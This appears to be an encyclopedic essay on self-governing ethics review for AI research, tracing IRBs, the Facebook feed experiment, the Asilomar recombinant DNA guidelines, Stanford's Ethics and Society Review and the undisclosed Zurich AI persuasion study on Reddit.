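# Self-governing ethics review bodies for AI research: design, durability and limits

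## What an ethics review body is, and why AI research has made its own

An ethics review body is a standing group that judges whether research, or the release of its outputs, is acceptable, either before the work starts or while it is under way. Hospitals and universities have had such groups for decades. In the United States, the committee that reviews research on human subjects is called an institutional review board (IRB); many other countries call it a research ethics committee. Experiments in artificial intelligence (AI) rarely come before an IRB, mostly because US law does not require it, and AI researchers and companies have set up their own committees, councils and panels. These bodies are self-governing, meaning that the people or companies under review create, staff or pay for them though no law requires it.

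Several other institutions do similar work. A regulator gets its powers from statute, whereas a self-governing body has only the powers its founders gave it. Internal auditors check whether staff followed the company's procedures, usually after the fact, and do not judge whether an experiment was a good idea. The board of directors sets strategy and can replace the chief executive, but it owes its legal duties to the company. A technical safety team builds safeguards and tests models, and an ethics review body may rely on its results. In practice these roles overlap, and much of what ethics boards do duplicates work that others in the company already do. It also matters a good deal whether a body's decisions are advisory or binding. The organisation may ignore advice, but a binding refusal stops the work unless a stated procedure overrules it.

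### How an institutional review board works

American review of human-subjects research grew out of scandals, among them the Tuskegee study, in which researchers watched syphilis run its course in Black men for 40 years with no outside evaluation. Sara Jordan (2019), in *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee*, traces the line from that disclosure to the Common Rule of 1991, a single text for research that 18 federal agencies and departments sponsor. The revised procedure appears in HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), a publication of the US Department of Health and Human Services. In outline it runs like this:

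1. The institution appoints a board of at least five people. At least one must work mainly outside science, and at least one must have no tie to the institution. A member with a conflicting interest in a project may supply information about it but takes no part in the review.
2. The researcher writes a protocol, which covers the purpose of the study, the choice of subjects, what will happen to them, how they will consent and how their data will stay confidential.
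3. The protocol then takes a route that depends on its risk. Some categories are exempt, including many surveys. Where the risk is minimal, meaning no greater than that of daily life or a routine examination, the chair or an experienced member can often handle the protocol without a meeting. That reviewer may approve a study but may not reject it.
4. Other protocols go to a meeting with a majority of the members present. The board has to find, among other things, that the design minimises risks to subjects, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the benefits to subjects and the importance of the knowledge, that the selection of subjects is fair, and that subjects will give informed consent.
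5. The board approves the study by majority vote, demands changes, or refuses. If it refuses, it must give written reasons, and the researcher may respond.
6. The board looks at the running study again at least once a year, unless the risk is minimal or only data analysis remains. Researchers must report changes before they make them and unexpected problems promptly. The board may send an observer, and it can suspend or end its approval.

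An IRB's decisions are binding, even though the institution under review may supply all but one of the board's members. The board's authority comes from the federal government, whose agencies support covered research only at institutions that have promised in writing to follow the rule. No covered study may begin until the board approves it.

### Why most AI research falls outside

The Common Rule applies to research that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. It does not cover research that a private company conducts with its own money (Social Science Space, *On the ethics of Facebook and drawing the right conclusions*, 2014), although many universities extend the rule to all their research on human subjects.

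AI research can also fall outside the rule for reasons other than funding. The rule defines a human subject as a living individual about whom the investigator obtains information, either by interacting with that person or from identifiable private records. A team that measures whether a model can write malicious software therefore has no human subject. Secondary research on publicly available information is exempt even where it identifies people, which probably exempts much of the work on text and images from the web. The rule also defines "research" as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge, so a company can argue that a test to choose between two versions of a product is not research.

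Even where an IRB has jurisdiction, it must leave out the risks that worry most critics of AI. According to HHS, a board should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". If a university psychologist studies how to make a chatbot more persuasive, the board may ask whether the conversations will distress the volunteers, but not what a political campaign might later do with the method. SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health secretary, recommended in *The protection of non subjects from research harm* that boards also identify and minimise risks to living people whom a study endangers although they are not its subjects. That would cover bystanders to an experiment, but not slower effects on society.

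### The Facebook experiment

In January 2012 Facebook ran an experiment that fell through these gaps. For one week, an algorithm removed some emotionally positive or negative posts from users' news feeds so that researchers could see whether moods spread online as they do in person, according to Discover's *Facebook Experiments on Users, Faces Blowback*. The Cornell Daily Sun (2014) puts the number of users at 689,003. Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion* reports that people who saw fewer negative posts used slightly more positive words and slightly fewer negative ones, and that seeing fewer positive posts had the opposite effect.

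The results were published in June 2014 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), and readers soon asked who had approved the study. Two of its three authors had worked on it at Cornell University. Cornell's IRB had concluded that no review was necessary because, a university spokesman told The Cornell Daily Sun, the Cornell researchers had only joined in early discussions and analysed the results. Facebook had collected the data. PNAS policy required studies to follow the Common Rule, but the journal's editor-in-chief, Inder Verma, wrote that Facebook, as a private company, had not been obliged to do so. He added that the company's practices might not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and allowing participants to opt out. Each institution could defend its own part, but no committee outside Facebook had reviewed the whole study.

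Facebook maintained that users had agreed to experiments by accepting its terms of service. In *Protecting human research participants in the age of big data*, Fiske and Hauser objected that people typically do not read such agreements and that commercial experiments offer no other protection. The current Common Rule is also stricter than Facebook was. Its exemption for brief, harmless behavioural experiments requires adult subjects to agree beforehand and, if the study involves deception, to agree to being misled. A university team that wanted to repeat the feed experiment without asking users first probably could not use that exemption.

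*Unexpected expectations* (Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler, 2019) reports that the anger surprised the people involved; one of the researchers received hundreds of worried emails. In *Research at Facebook*, the company's chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, conceded that it should have considered non-experimental methods and had a wider and more senior group review the work. He announced a panel of senior researchers and staff from engineering, legal, privacy and policy. It would examine any project that studied particular groups of people or deeply personal material, such as emotions.

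By 2016 the procedure had become more definite. *Research review at Facebook* (Jackman, 2016) describes how employees first took each proposed research project to a research lead, an expert in the field with training in research ethics. The lead could quickly approve routine product tests, such as changing a button's colour. Sensitive proposals went to a group of five with experience in research, ethics, law and policy, which often sought advice from others, including people outside the company. Work on these proposals began only when the whole group agreed that the benefits were clear and that the possible harms had been addressed.

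On paper this is stricter than an IRB, since a single member can hold up a project that a majority would pass. But the research lead decides what the group sees, and the group counts benefits to Facebook, which the Common Rule does not provide for. Jackman's account is also the company's own, and it doesn't give the number of projects the group refused or changed. She and her colleague Lauri Kanerva also described the process in a law review. The Future of Privacy Forum's *W&L Law Review Publishes First-ever Disclosure of Facebook Internal Review Process* reports their argument that existing research ethics does not always fit the problems of industry. They have a point, but Facebook itself then decided what would fit.

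### What counts as an experiment at a frontier developer

The feed study at least had people in it, so an IRB would have known what to ask. That is less true of a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general AI models of its time. Its experiments include:

- training runs, the computations in which a model is made or further trained. Developers cannot fully predict what the finished model will be able to do, and if the model can use software tools during training, it may cause harm before the run is over;
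- tests of dangerous capabilities, in which staff or contractors try to find out whether a model can, say, break into a computer network or help someone design a pathogen. Such a test is only as safe as the enclosure around it;
- internal deployment of agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks by themselves, with access to the company's code and computers and perhaps before any customer has used them;
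- trials on users, where the company gives different people different versions of a model and compares what happens.

Only the trials clearly have human subjects in the Common Rule's sense, and even then the rule doesn't cover a company that funds its own trials. The others could harm people who have never heard of the experiment. A yearly review would also come too late for a run that lasts a few months.

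Jordan made an early attempt to design a committee for this sort of hazard. She thought the best model was the institutional biosafety committee, the local panel that reviews recombinant DNA work and goes back to the biologists' Asilomar conference of 1975. Biosafety committees sort organisms into four risk groups and give riskier groups more scrutiny. Jordan did the same for AI. From lowest risk to highest, her groups contain game software that adjusts to the player; autocorrect and diagnostic programs that may erode human skill; systems to which people form emotional bonds; and superintelligent systems that could escape human control.

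A local committee would only need to be told about the mildest projects, would have to approve riskier ones before they began, and would pass the most serious to a federal committee. Jordan included in this last group the deployment of any system without a reliable way to switch it off. Each local committee would have at least seven members, one of them from outside the institution, and a public register would list the projects. The committee would rule on the risks of a specific project and would not debate the value of AI research in general.

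The proposal was only partly for self-government, since the federal committee would have needed authority from Congress. Jordan's examples now look dated, because they mostly concern deployment and contact with people or animals, and none is about training a large model. Her warnings are less dated. She cautioned that powerful interests may capture a review board, and that a board without money, investigators or a strong agency behind it may be unable to enforce anything.

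### Five design questions

Anyone who sets up a review body inside or alongside an AI company has to decide what it is responsible for, how it is legally structured, who its members are, how it makes decisions and what resources it has. These five questions come from academic work on AI ethics boards.

A company's ethics review body may simply advise management on research priorities and business partners. It may also interpret the company's published principles, oversee particular projects and releases, or watch for extreme risks. In an unusual arrangement, it may choose some of the company's directors. Overseeing projects is the role most like an IRB's, but it is concerned with safety in general rather than the protection of research subjects.

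An internal body consists of employees. They hear about things early and know whom to ask, but management can dismiss them or close the body. An external body is a separate legal entity, usually under contract to the company. It is more independent but has a harder time finding out what is happening inside the company. Meta's Oversight Board is an external body, though it rules on content on Meta's platforms and does not review research. Meta pays a trust, the trust funds a company, and that company contracts with the board's members.

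The founders must decide who picks the first members, since a bad start can cause the whole body to fail, and who picks their successors. They must also decide how long members serve, what expertise they bring, how much time they give and whether they are paid. The grounds for removal matter more than they seem to, because a company that can remove a member over an unwelcome ruling has leverage over every later ruling.

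To make decisions, a review body needs a voting rule, a quorum and someone with the right to call a meeting. If only the company can call one, the body may not meet during an emergency. Whether the body's decisions bind the company depends on its legal rights. A company that breaks its contract with the body would typically owe compensation, but the body could not make it comply. Rights under company law, for instance through a special class of shares, are easier to enforce. A body with neither a contract nor such rights can publish its view, or its members can resign.

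A review body's resources include money, information and outside expertise. If the company renews the funding every year, it has leverage over the body, which is why Meta paid its trust several years in advance. Information is harder to secure because the company can withhold a document or hide the important page in a very long document, so a careful body develops its own sources among staff and auditors.

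### For and against self-governance

The best argument for self-governance is that the people who build AI systems know most about them and can learn of a colleague's experiment while there is still time to change it. They can also act sooner than a legislature. *Building Data and AI Ethics Committees* gives the example of human embryonic stem cell research. In 2001 the US government restricted federal money for that research but gave no guidance on its ethics, so the National Academies, which advise the country on science, convened experts to write guidelines, and research institutions set up oversight committees that no federal rule required. Researchers' consent also matters, because people who helped write the rules have more reason to bring forward an awkward project. Jordan lists deliberate evasion among the known results of boards that lack resources or a proper appeal.

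The first objection to self-governed review is the conflict of interest. A company that pays for its own review can choose the reviewers, decide what they see and shut the body down if it causes trouble. Sue Coons reported the same doubt about commercial IRBs, whose customers are the sponsors and scientists under review. Companies' motives are also mixed. *Building Data and AI Ethics Committees* recommends that organisations develop their ethics capacity partly because it can help them shape governance "rather than inviting strict oversight", and a company with that aim has little reason to create a committee that can refuse it anything. A conflict of interest does not necessarily make review ineffective, since most members of a university's IRB can be colleagues of the researchers they review. The larger difference is enforcement. A university that ignores its IRB risks losing its federal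 research money, while a company that ignores its own panel risks resignations and some bad press if outsiders find out.

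## Recombinant DNA: scientists who set up review of their own experiments

The threat of losing federal money also backed the best-known case in which scientists arranged the review of their own experiments. In the early 1970s molecular biologists learned to cut and join DNA from two unrelated organisms and put the result, which they called recombinant DNA, into a bacterium that copied the foreign genes whenever it divided. They usually used *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), some strains of which live in the human gut. A few of the biologists worried that an altered strain might escape and spread tumour genes or resistance to antibiotics.

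### The pause of 1974

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, dropped one such experiment before any rules existed. He had planned to splice DNA from SV40, a monkey virus with tumour genes, to the DNA of a virus that infects bacteria. His graduate student Janet Mertz described the plan at a summer course in 1971, and one of her instructors, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to talk him out of it. Cook-Deegan tells this story in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a history for a US bioethics commission.

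By 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) had built a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, that carried resistance to an antibiotic. *E. coli* copied the plasmid and used its genes. Other laboratories asked for plasmids, some of them for the kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up. Berg recalled in Time's *Doomsday* that he was "really shocked". Meanwhile, worried biologists had asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. The Academy turned to Berg, who gathered a small committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 1974.

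That July, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists throughout the world to put off two kinds of experiment, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. One would give bacteria toxin genes or antibiotic resistance that they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in a bacterium. They also asked the director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that they were judging potential rather than demonstrated risks, and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen. Cohen and Boyer, who were among those with the most to lose from the pause, both signed.

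Cook-Deegan knows of no violation of the pause in the seven months before the meeting. Nobody was checking, but the field was small and the pause was narrow and short.

### Matching containment to risk

About 150 people met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They included 52 foreign scientists from 15 countries, 16 members of the press and four lawyers, according to NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976). Alexander Capron, who attended and later ran a presidential bioethics commission, told Michigan Public (2025) that the participants were mostly excited about doing the work.

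They agreed, though not unanimously, that most of it should resume under safeguards. The scheme that Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out had four levels of containment:

- minimal risk: the ordinary habits of a clinical laboratory, such as wearing a coat and not eating at the bench;
- low risk: access for laboratory staff only, and safety cabinets for any step likely to throw droplets into the air;
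- moderate risk: gloves, air pressure below that of the surroundings, and bacteria and plasmids that multiply poorly outside the laboratory;
- high risk: airlocks, showers on the way out, treatment of air and waste, and strains whose weakness the researchers have rigorously tested.

A few experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, were too dangerous even for the highest containment level. The scientists wanted to start with strict standards and relax them as they learned more.

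The scheme included weakened strains of bacteria, because a bacterium that cannot survive outside the laboratory does much less harm if a technician is careless or a cabinet is faulty. The participants agreed to make improved strains freely available to every interested investigator, so a laboratory could use the safest strains without falling behind its rivals.

### From a statement to a review system

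The NIH had set up its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee in October 1974, as the letter had asked. The committee met on the day Asilomar ended and adopted the draft statement as interim rules for federally funded research. Formal guidelines followed in June 1976.

*A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) lists the committee's 14 members at that time. Thirteen were scientists or physicians, and one of them, David Hogness, had signed the 1974 letter. The fourteenth was a professor of public affairs. Researchers largely wrote the first rules, though the NIH later brought in more people from outside science.

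The guidelines gave each permitted type of experiment two grades. The first, from P1 to P4, covered the laboratory and followed Asilomar's four levels fairly closely. The second, from EK1 to EK3, covered the *E. coli* and whatever carried the foreign DNA into it. EK1 meant the standard laboratory strain, K-12. At EK2, only about one altered bacterium in 100 million was expected to survive outside the laboratory, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. EK3 also required tests in animals.

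The guidelines sorted experiments by the source of the DNA, and the national committee did not vote on every one. The principal investigator, the scientist in charge of the project, had to supervise staff safety and report any failure of containment. A local biosafety committee at each institution oversaw compliance, and the institution filed a memorandum of agreement with the NIH. The national committee evaluated new bacteria and plasmids, and the NIH director then decided whether to certify them.

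### One experiment: the rat insulin gene

In early 1977 a UCSF team was racing Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard and another at the City of Hope hospital to clone the rat insulin gene. The Asilomar conference had classed DNA from warm-blooded animals as moderate risk because it might contain hidden viruses. For mammalian DNA the NIH had so far certified only two plasmids, both at EK2. UCSF scientists preferred their own new plasmid, pBR322, which was easier to use and, they expected, safer.

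Boyer asked the NIH to approve the plasmid pBR322 in December 1976. The national committee met in mid-January, approved it provisionally and asked for more data before the director certified it. Boyer phoned the news from Miami to a colleague in his laboratory, who phoned Axel Ullrich, a German postdoctoral researcher six months into his stay in the United States. Ullrich took the provisional approval as permission to use the plasmid and began work. So did another postdoctoral researcher, who was cloning the gene for rat growth hormone.

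At a laboratory meeting on 4 February the team learned that the director had not certified the plasmid. They stopped making new clones but kept growing and examining the existing ones until at least 3 March, for which UCSF's biosafety committee later wrote that it had found "no satisfactory explanation". The laboratory's head, William Rutter, then telephoned DeWitt Stetten, the NIH's deputy director for science, who had chaired the national committee when the guidelines came out. They agreed to destroy the bacteria, which Ullrich did on 19 March, and to make no formal report. Ullrich repeated the work with a less convenient plasmid, certified in April, and in May the university announced the first cloning of a mammalian gene without mentioning the breach.

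The local committee's chairman heard rumours that month from a technician. His committee discussed the matter in June but did not have enough detail to recognise a violation. The NIH office in charge of the guidelines apparently found out in September, when Nicholas Wade, a reporter for *Science*, rang to ask about it. Senate hearings followed, and the investigations at UCSF and the NIH ended with no further action. In a later patent suit, a federal district court found that the researchers had knowingly broken the guidelines after 4 February. The university had appealed, and the case was still open when Cook-Deegan wrote.

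Nobody was hurt, and tests in May 1977 confirmed that pBR322 was safer than the certified alternatives. But the episode is discouraging as a trial of the review system. The investigators did not report themselves, a senior official helped keep the matter informal, and the local committee knew less than a technician did. Cook-Deegan also points to a mismatch in pace, since the national committee met every three months while the laboratories were competing day by day and sometimes hour by hour.

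### Grants, and companies without them

The NIH guidelines were never law. At first they bound only research that the NIH supported, and then other federal agencies adopted them for their own grantees (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Since the NIH funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects, it could stop most work by withholding money. It once held up the recombinant DNA grants of Charles Thomas, a Harvard biologist, for five months while investigators looked into a missing memorandum. They concluded that he had followed the safety rules throughout.

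Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), received the harshest penalties. In July 1980 he put recombinant DNA into two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy, after telling both patients that he would not use it. UCLA's biosafety committee and institutional review board had initially deferred to each other. Cline then promised to cut the DNA into fragments, which took the experiment outside the recombinant DNA rules and probably made it less safe. The review board rejected his plan the day after he finished treating the second patient. He resigned as head of his department, lost several grants, and for three years had to attach the investigators' report to new grant applications. His offence was mostly in how he had treated the patients, so the case shows more about the force of federal funding than about the biosafety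 rules.

The NIH could not withdraw grants from companies that took no federal money. When Boyer's group at UCSF made bacteria produce the hormone somatostatin in 1977, the NIH received no memorandum because Genentech, a young company, had paid for the work. Companies also had a commercial reason not to disclose their work. Congress was then considering bills that would have extended the rules to industry. Whale (1977) warned in *Memorandum on Disclosure of Confidential Information Under Recombinant DNA Statute* that early disclosure under such a law could make it impossible to get a patent unless the law protected confidential information.

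None of those bills passed, and the NIH relied on voluntary compliance instead. The NIH (1994) guidelines still had a section called "Voluntary Compliance". *Questions and Answers regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions* also offered to shorten the handling of a patent application by up to six months if the inventor certified compliance with the NIH guidelines. Inventors could leave out any part of the guidelines that would make them lose proprietary or patent rights, which protected trade secrets but made the certificate less informative.

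By the early 1980s many companies had sent the NIH information about their experiments and asked for approval. This is encouraging, but the submissions don't show what other companies did, and a certificate was only the applicant's own statement. Frontier AI developers, like those companies, pay for their own research, so a voluntary scheme for them would need some reward or penalty other than grants.

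### Public trust and the narrow agenda

Many people outside the laboratories objected to biologists settling the matter among themselves. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard, the city council imposed its own moratorium on recombinant DNA research and lifted it in early 1977 after a bitter debate. Several other local governments also imposed pauses. When the National Academy of Sciences held a symposium on the research that March, protesters sang and unrolled a banner, and Cambridge's mayor, Alfred Vellucci, came to complain that nobody had invited him and to ask who would control the research.

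Congress had two bills before it at the time, and fourteen more followed over the next few years. Cook-Deegan gives several reasons why the push for a law faded. Scientists were coming to believe that the risk of accidents was small, the first cloned genes drew attention to the benefits, and researchers lobbied hard. He considers faith in scientific self-regulation arguably the most important reason. If so, the outcome was partly luck, because the UCSF breach stayed out of the news during the months when Congress was most likely to act. He suspects that earlier publicity could have brought stricter and less flexible rules.

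Critics have also objected to what the scientists left out. The Asilomar statement deals with laboratory accidents and does not discuss biological weapons or the alteration of human genes. It mentions wider uses in only one sentence, about problems that might arise in industry, medicine and agriculture. In 1980 the general secretaries of three national religious bodies (Protestant, Catholic and Jewish) wrote to President Carter that no government agency or committee was "addressing the fundamental ethical questions in a major way".

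One defence of the narrow agenda is that a committee works better when its task is narrow. Cook-Deegan observes that the national committee was good at judging particular experiments, but that its few attempts to lead a national debate had little success. He would leave the large questions to a separate commission. This division of labour is reasonable, but it justifies the narrow agenda only if another body takes up the large questions, and in 1975 no such body existed for genetic engineering.

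A presidential commission took up the clerics' complaint, and in 1984 the NIH committee set up a working group on human gene therapy under an ethicist, LeRoy Walters. The group drew up more than a hundred questions for researchers to answer before they put genes into patients. By the end of 1996 the committee had considered 149 gene therapy proposals, mostly in public. Walters thought the committee benefited from its open meetings, its rotating membership and its use of experts who were not direct competitors of the applicants.

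### How long the system lasted

The NIH loosened its guidelines quickly. It issued a major revision in late 1978 and then amended the text roughly every three months for some years. Today the University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) lists cloning in *E. coli* K-12 among the exempt experiments, unless the DNA comes from dangerous pathogens, so the rat insulin experiment would probably be exempt. The founders had hoped the rules would loosen. Researchers have little reason to cooperate with a review body whose rules can only get stricter.

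As laboratory work needed less review, the national committee came to deal mainly with gene therapy, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also regulated. In 1996 the NIH's director, Harold Varmus, proposed abolishing the committee as redundant. After protests, the NIH (1996) proposed instead to cut it from 25 members to 15 and have it discuss novel experiments in public but no longer approve them.

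The committee's role grew again after Jesse Gelsinger, a volunteer in a gene-therapy trial, died in 1999. But in 2014 the Institute of Medicine, part of the National Academies, advised the NIH to send the committee only exceptional proposals, and very few then qualified. In 2018 the NIH proposed ending the reviews because, it said, other bodies already oversaw this research well. The reviews ended in April 2019, when the NIH (2019) renamed the committee and turned it towards emerging technologies in general. The NIH also closed a national database of gene-transfer studies, as Melinda Young reported in the medical press, so outsiders lost a source of information as well as a forum.

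The local committees continued after the national committee's reviews ended. The NIH describes them as overseeing nearly all research with recombinant or synthetic DNA at their institutions. They had always done much of the reviewing. In a set of questions and answers on the change, the NIH (2019) noted that only about a fifth of gene-transfer protocols had ever gone to public review. The national committee's reviews lasted more than 40 years, though with much less power in the last two decades, and the local committees have operated for more than 50.

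### The fiftieth anniversary

In February 2025 more than 300 people met at Asilomar to reconsider the 1975 conference. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* describes a much more varied group than the original, with regulators, social scientists, entrepreneurs and artists as well as biologists. The programme this time included biological weapons and artificial intelligence, according to the Science History Institute's *2025 Gordon Cain Conference*. The meeting began with a mock burial of the 1975 conference on the beach, according to a news report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society.

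Opinion on the original Asilomar meeting remains divided. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, writes that anyone who uses insulin should be grateful for genetic engineering and for Asilomar, since engineered microbes now make the drug. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that letting scientists govern themselves gave them autonomy in the short run but led to distrust later. Both may be right. The pause and the guidelines let useful research go ahead without a known disaster, but the hazards turned out to be small, so the system never had to contain a serious one. It is harder to establish whether self-governance caused later distrust of biotechnology, because people had other reasons to be suspicious, including the companies that sold the products.

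The 2025 meeting produced no joint statement, according to Inf'OGM, a French group that campaigns on genetically modified organisms. Agreement had been easier in 1975, when the participants were mostly molecular biologists and mainly had to decide whether and how to resume their own experiments.

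## Universities and conferences: review tied to grants and to publication

The NIH could make biologists follow its guidelines because it paid for most of their work. In 2020 Stanford University began using grants in the same way for AI research, though the sums were much smaller. Researchers who win a grant from a participating Stanford programme receive the money only after discussing the project's risks to society with a faculty panel, the Ethics and Society Review. AI conferences can instead refuse to publish a paper, but by then the work is usually finished.

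### Stanford's panel

Most AI research at Stanford goes ahead without an IRB. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research*, explain that the panel's founders chose funding as their lever because it gives a university a rare moment of influence over researchers. Their partner was the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which runs grant competitions across the university. The review goes like this:

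1. Applicants attach a statement to their proposal, usually of a page or so. The first part describes the main risks to society as a whole, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. The second part sets out principles that anyone in the field should follow to reduce those risks, and the design decisions that apply them in this project.
2. The funder judges the scientific merit of all the proposals and passes on only those that it would like to support.
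3. At least two panel members read each proposal, one who knows the broad field and one with a different perspective. Each gives a level of concern from 1 to 5, which the applicants do not see, and written comments, which they do. The first year's members came from nine departments, including anthropology, computer science, medicine and philosophy.
4. The panel meets to discuss the proposals that worry its members most. It clears some projects at once and asks the other applicants to respond.
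5. The panel's chairs handle the rest of the exchange, by email or in a meeting. The members' first comments are anonymous, so nobody has to fall out with a colleague down the corridor.
6. The chairs send a recommendation to the funder, which makes the final decision and releases the money.

Strictly speaking the panel is advisory, since HAI can overrule it. But it can hold up a grant, and applicants know that.

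The founders added the second part of the statement after seeing early applicants use the first to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely. This made the projects look safer without changing them.

The panel has obtained firm commitments from some teams and fairly weak ones from others. One large team, with six faculty members, planned to build AI tutors and try them in schools. The panel asked whether schools might use the tutors to replace teachers and whose data the team would collect. It also asked whether a system rewarded for keeping pupils engaged would focus on those likely to stay anyway. The team agreed to design the software for use with a teacher in the room, test it with diverse groups of pupils and work with experts on educational equity.

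Another team wanted to build a sensor that detects stress at work. The team recognised that an oppressive employer could misuse it, but promised only to take privacy seriously. After written comments and a meeting, the team promised that every paper from the project would explain the design's privacy features and why they matter. The panel thought this appropriate to the level of risk. These explanations may influence other researchers, but they would not stop a company from building the sensor without the privacy features.

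### The first evaluation

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, 6 for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. It asked all six large-grant teams and ten of the seed-grant teams (29%) to respond to its comments, and three of those ten went through more than one round. The panel eventually supported every project, although at least one member had been interested in vetoing several. For 26 of the 35 seed proposals, panel members raised a risk that the applicants had not mentioned, most often harm to a particular group of people.

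Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the lead researchers of the 35 seed projects and received 26 answers, covering 23 projects. Fifteen respondents (58%) said that the review had influenced the design of their research, though five of them only "somewhat" agreed. With so few answers, the 95% confidence interval given in Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* is wide, from 37% to 77%. All respondents were willing to go through the review again, but more than a third of those whom the panel had not asked for a response would do so only if the funder required it.

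The answers are also self-reports from people whom the funder had just chosen for a grant. Nobody compared their projects with similar ones that had no review, or asked about their attitudes beforehand. A few participants had applied because of the review, so they may have cared more about ethics than the average computer scientist.

Of the 16 researchers interviewed, four could name a specific change to their project. One engineer's team, which had planned to study well-being in buildings, was thinking of making privacy its main research question. Six others said it was too early to tell. Another said the comments might have led to changes, but they concerned data the team had already collected, so even a review at the grant stage can evidently come too late.

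Most respondents (20 of 26) agreed that the panel should be able to reject an especially troubling proposal. In the interviews, some researchers worried that fear of possible harms would prevent work on important questions. One medical researcher questioned how much authority the panel should have, because an IRB that passed too many harmful experiments would be in serious trouble, while the panel would face no such consequences.

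### What became of the programme

Stanford HAI (2024) reported in a submission to the US National Science Foundation that by November 2024 the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth more than $67 million, from over 250 researchers. Bias was a risk in 80% of the HAI projects and deliberate misuse in 61%. Applicants now get a template with examples of common risks, because researchers in the first year found it hard to start from a blank page. Stanford HAI describes the panel's work as coaching. It adds that the panel tells the funder when a project's benefits do not seem to outweigh its risks, but does not give the number of such cases.

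Those examples influenced at least one team, which was developing an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. While writing their statement, the researchers realised that someone could use it to find poisons. They first proposed to publicise the algorithm's intended uses and monitor how people used it, but the panel encouraged them to do more. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, decided that the existing guidance was inadequate and returned to the panel, which began to develop a framework for addressing misuse of AI in biomedicine. Frontier developers face much the same problem when they test whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

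The review still exists. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants*, a call for proposals due in August 2026, asks for a one-page statement and lists the panel's recommendations among the selection criteria. HAI expected to make about 25 grants of up to $75,000 each. Stanford HAI's *Collaborative Coding, Better Scaling, Health Tracking* (2026) reports that 272 teams entered the previous round and 29 won grants. If the panel still sees only the proposals that the funder wants to support, most applicants write a statement that no panel member reads. They may still learn something from writing it. One engineer in the first evaluation described spending two hours with colleagues thinking of bad uses for their own technology, so that the panel would not embarrass them.

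A researcher who dislikes the panel's demands can look for money elsewhere. Bernstein and colleagues cite this option when they argue that the review does not threaten academic freedom, but it also limits what the review can prevent. Review by a larger funder is harder to avoid. The European Union's Horizon 2020 research programme applied ethics review to all proposals it was considering for funding, according to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*. Applicants filled in a checklist of ethical issues, two or more outside experts screened the proposals that raised any, and the serious cases received a fuller assessment.

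### Zurich: advice that researchers could ignore

An ethics committee at the University of Zurich warned researchers about an AI experiment well before it began, but had no grant to withhold. In April 2024 the committee, part of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences, received a request to review a project on whether AI could reduce polarisation in political debate. A university spokeswoman told Ho (2025) that one of the project's four studies would use chatbots in online forums. The committee called that study "exceptionally challenging" and wanted the researchers to justify their approach better, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. Swissinfo reported that the committee also advised the researchers to tell participants as much as possible and to comply fully with the platform's rules.

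The experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025, according to Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). The team used several accounts to post AI-written comments in r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. For some comments, one language model guessed the original poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts so that another model could tailor the argument. The accounts' false identities included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The researchers did not tell the forum's users or volunteer moderators about the experiment, and the forum's rules did not allow AI-generated comments.

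*Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (Retraction Watch, 2025) reports the researchers' defence that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, that they had checked every comment for harm before posting it, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. The first point has some force, because people may well respond differently if they know they are arguing with a machine. But it does not explain why the team did not tell the moderators in advance, who said they were happy to help researchers who approached them first. The moderators also pointed out that OpenAI had tested the persuasiveness of its models on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without experimenting on anyone who had not consented. That method could not show how the forum's own users would react, but it might have answered part of the question.

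The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and complained to the university. Casey Fiesler, who had studied the reaction to Facebook's news feed experiment, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. The moderators also asked the university to block publication. It replied that it had no power to do so, and that doing so would be disproportionate because the findings were important and the risks minimal.

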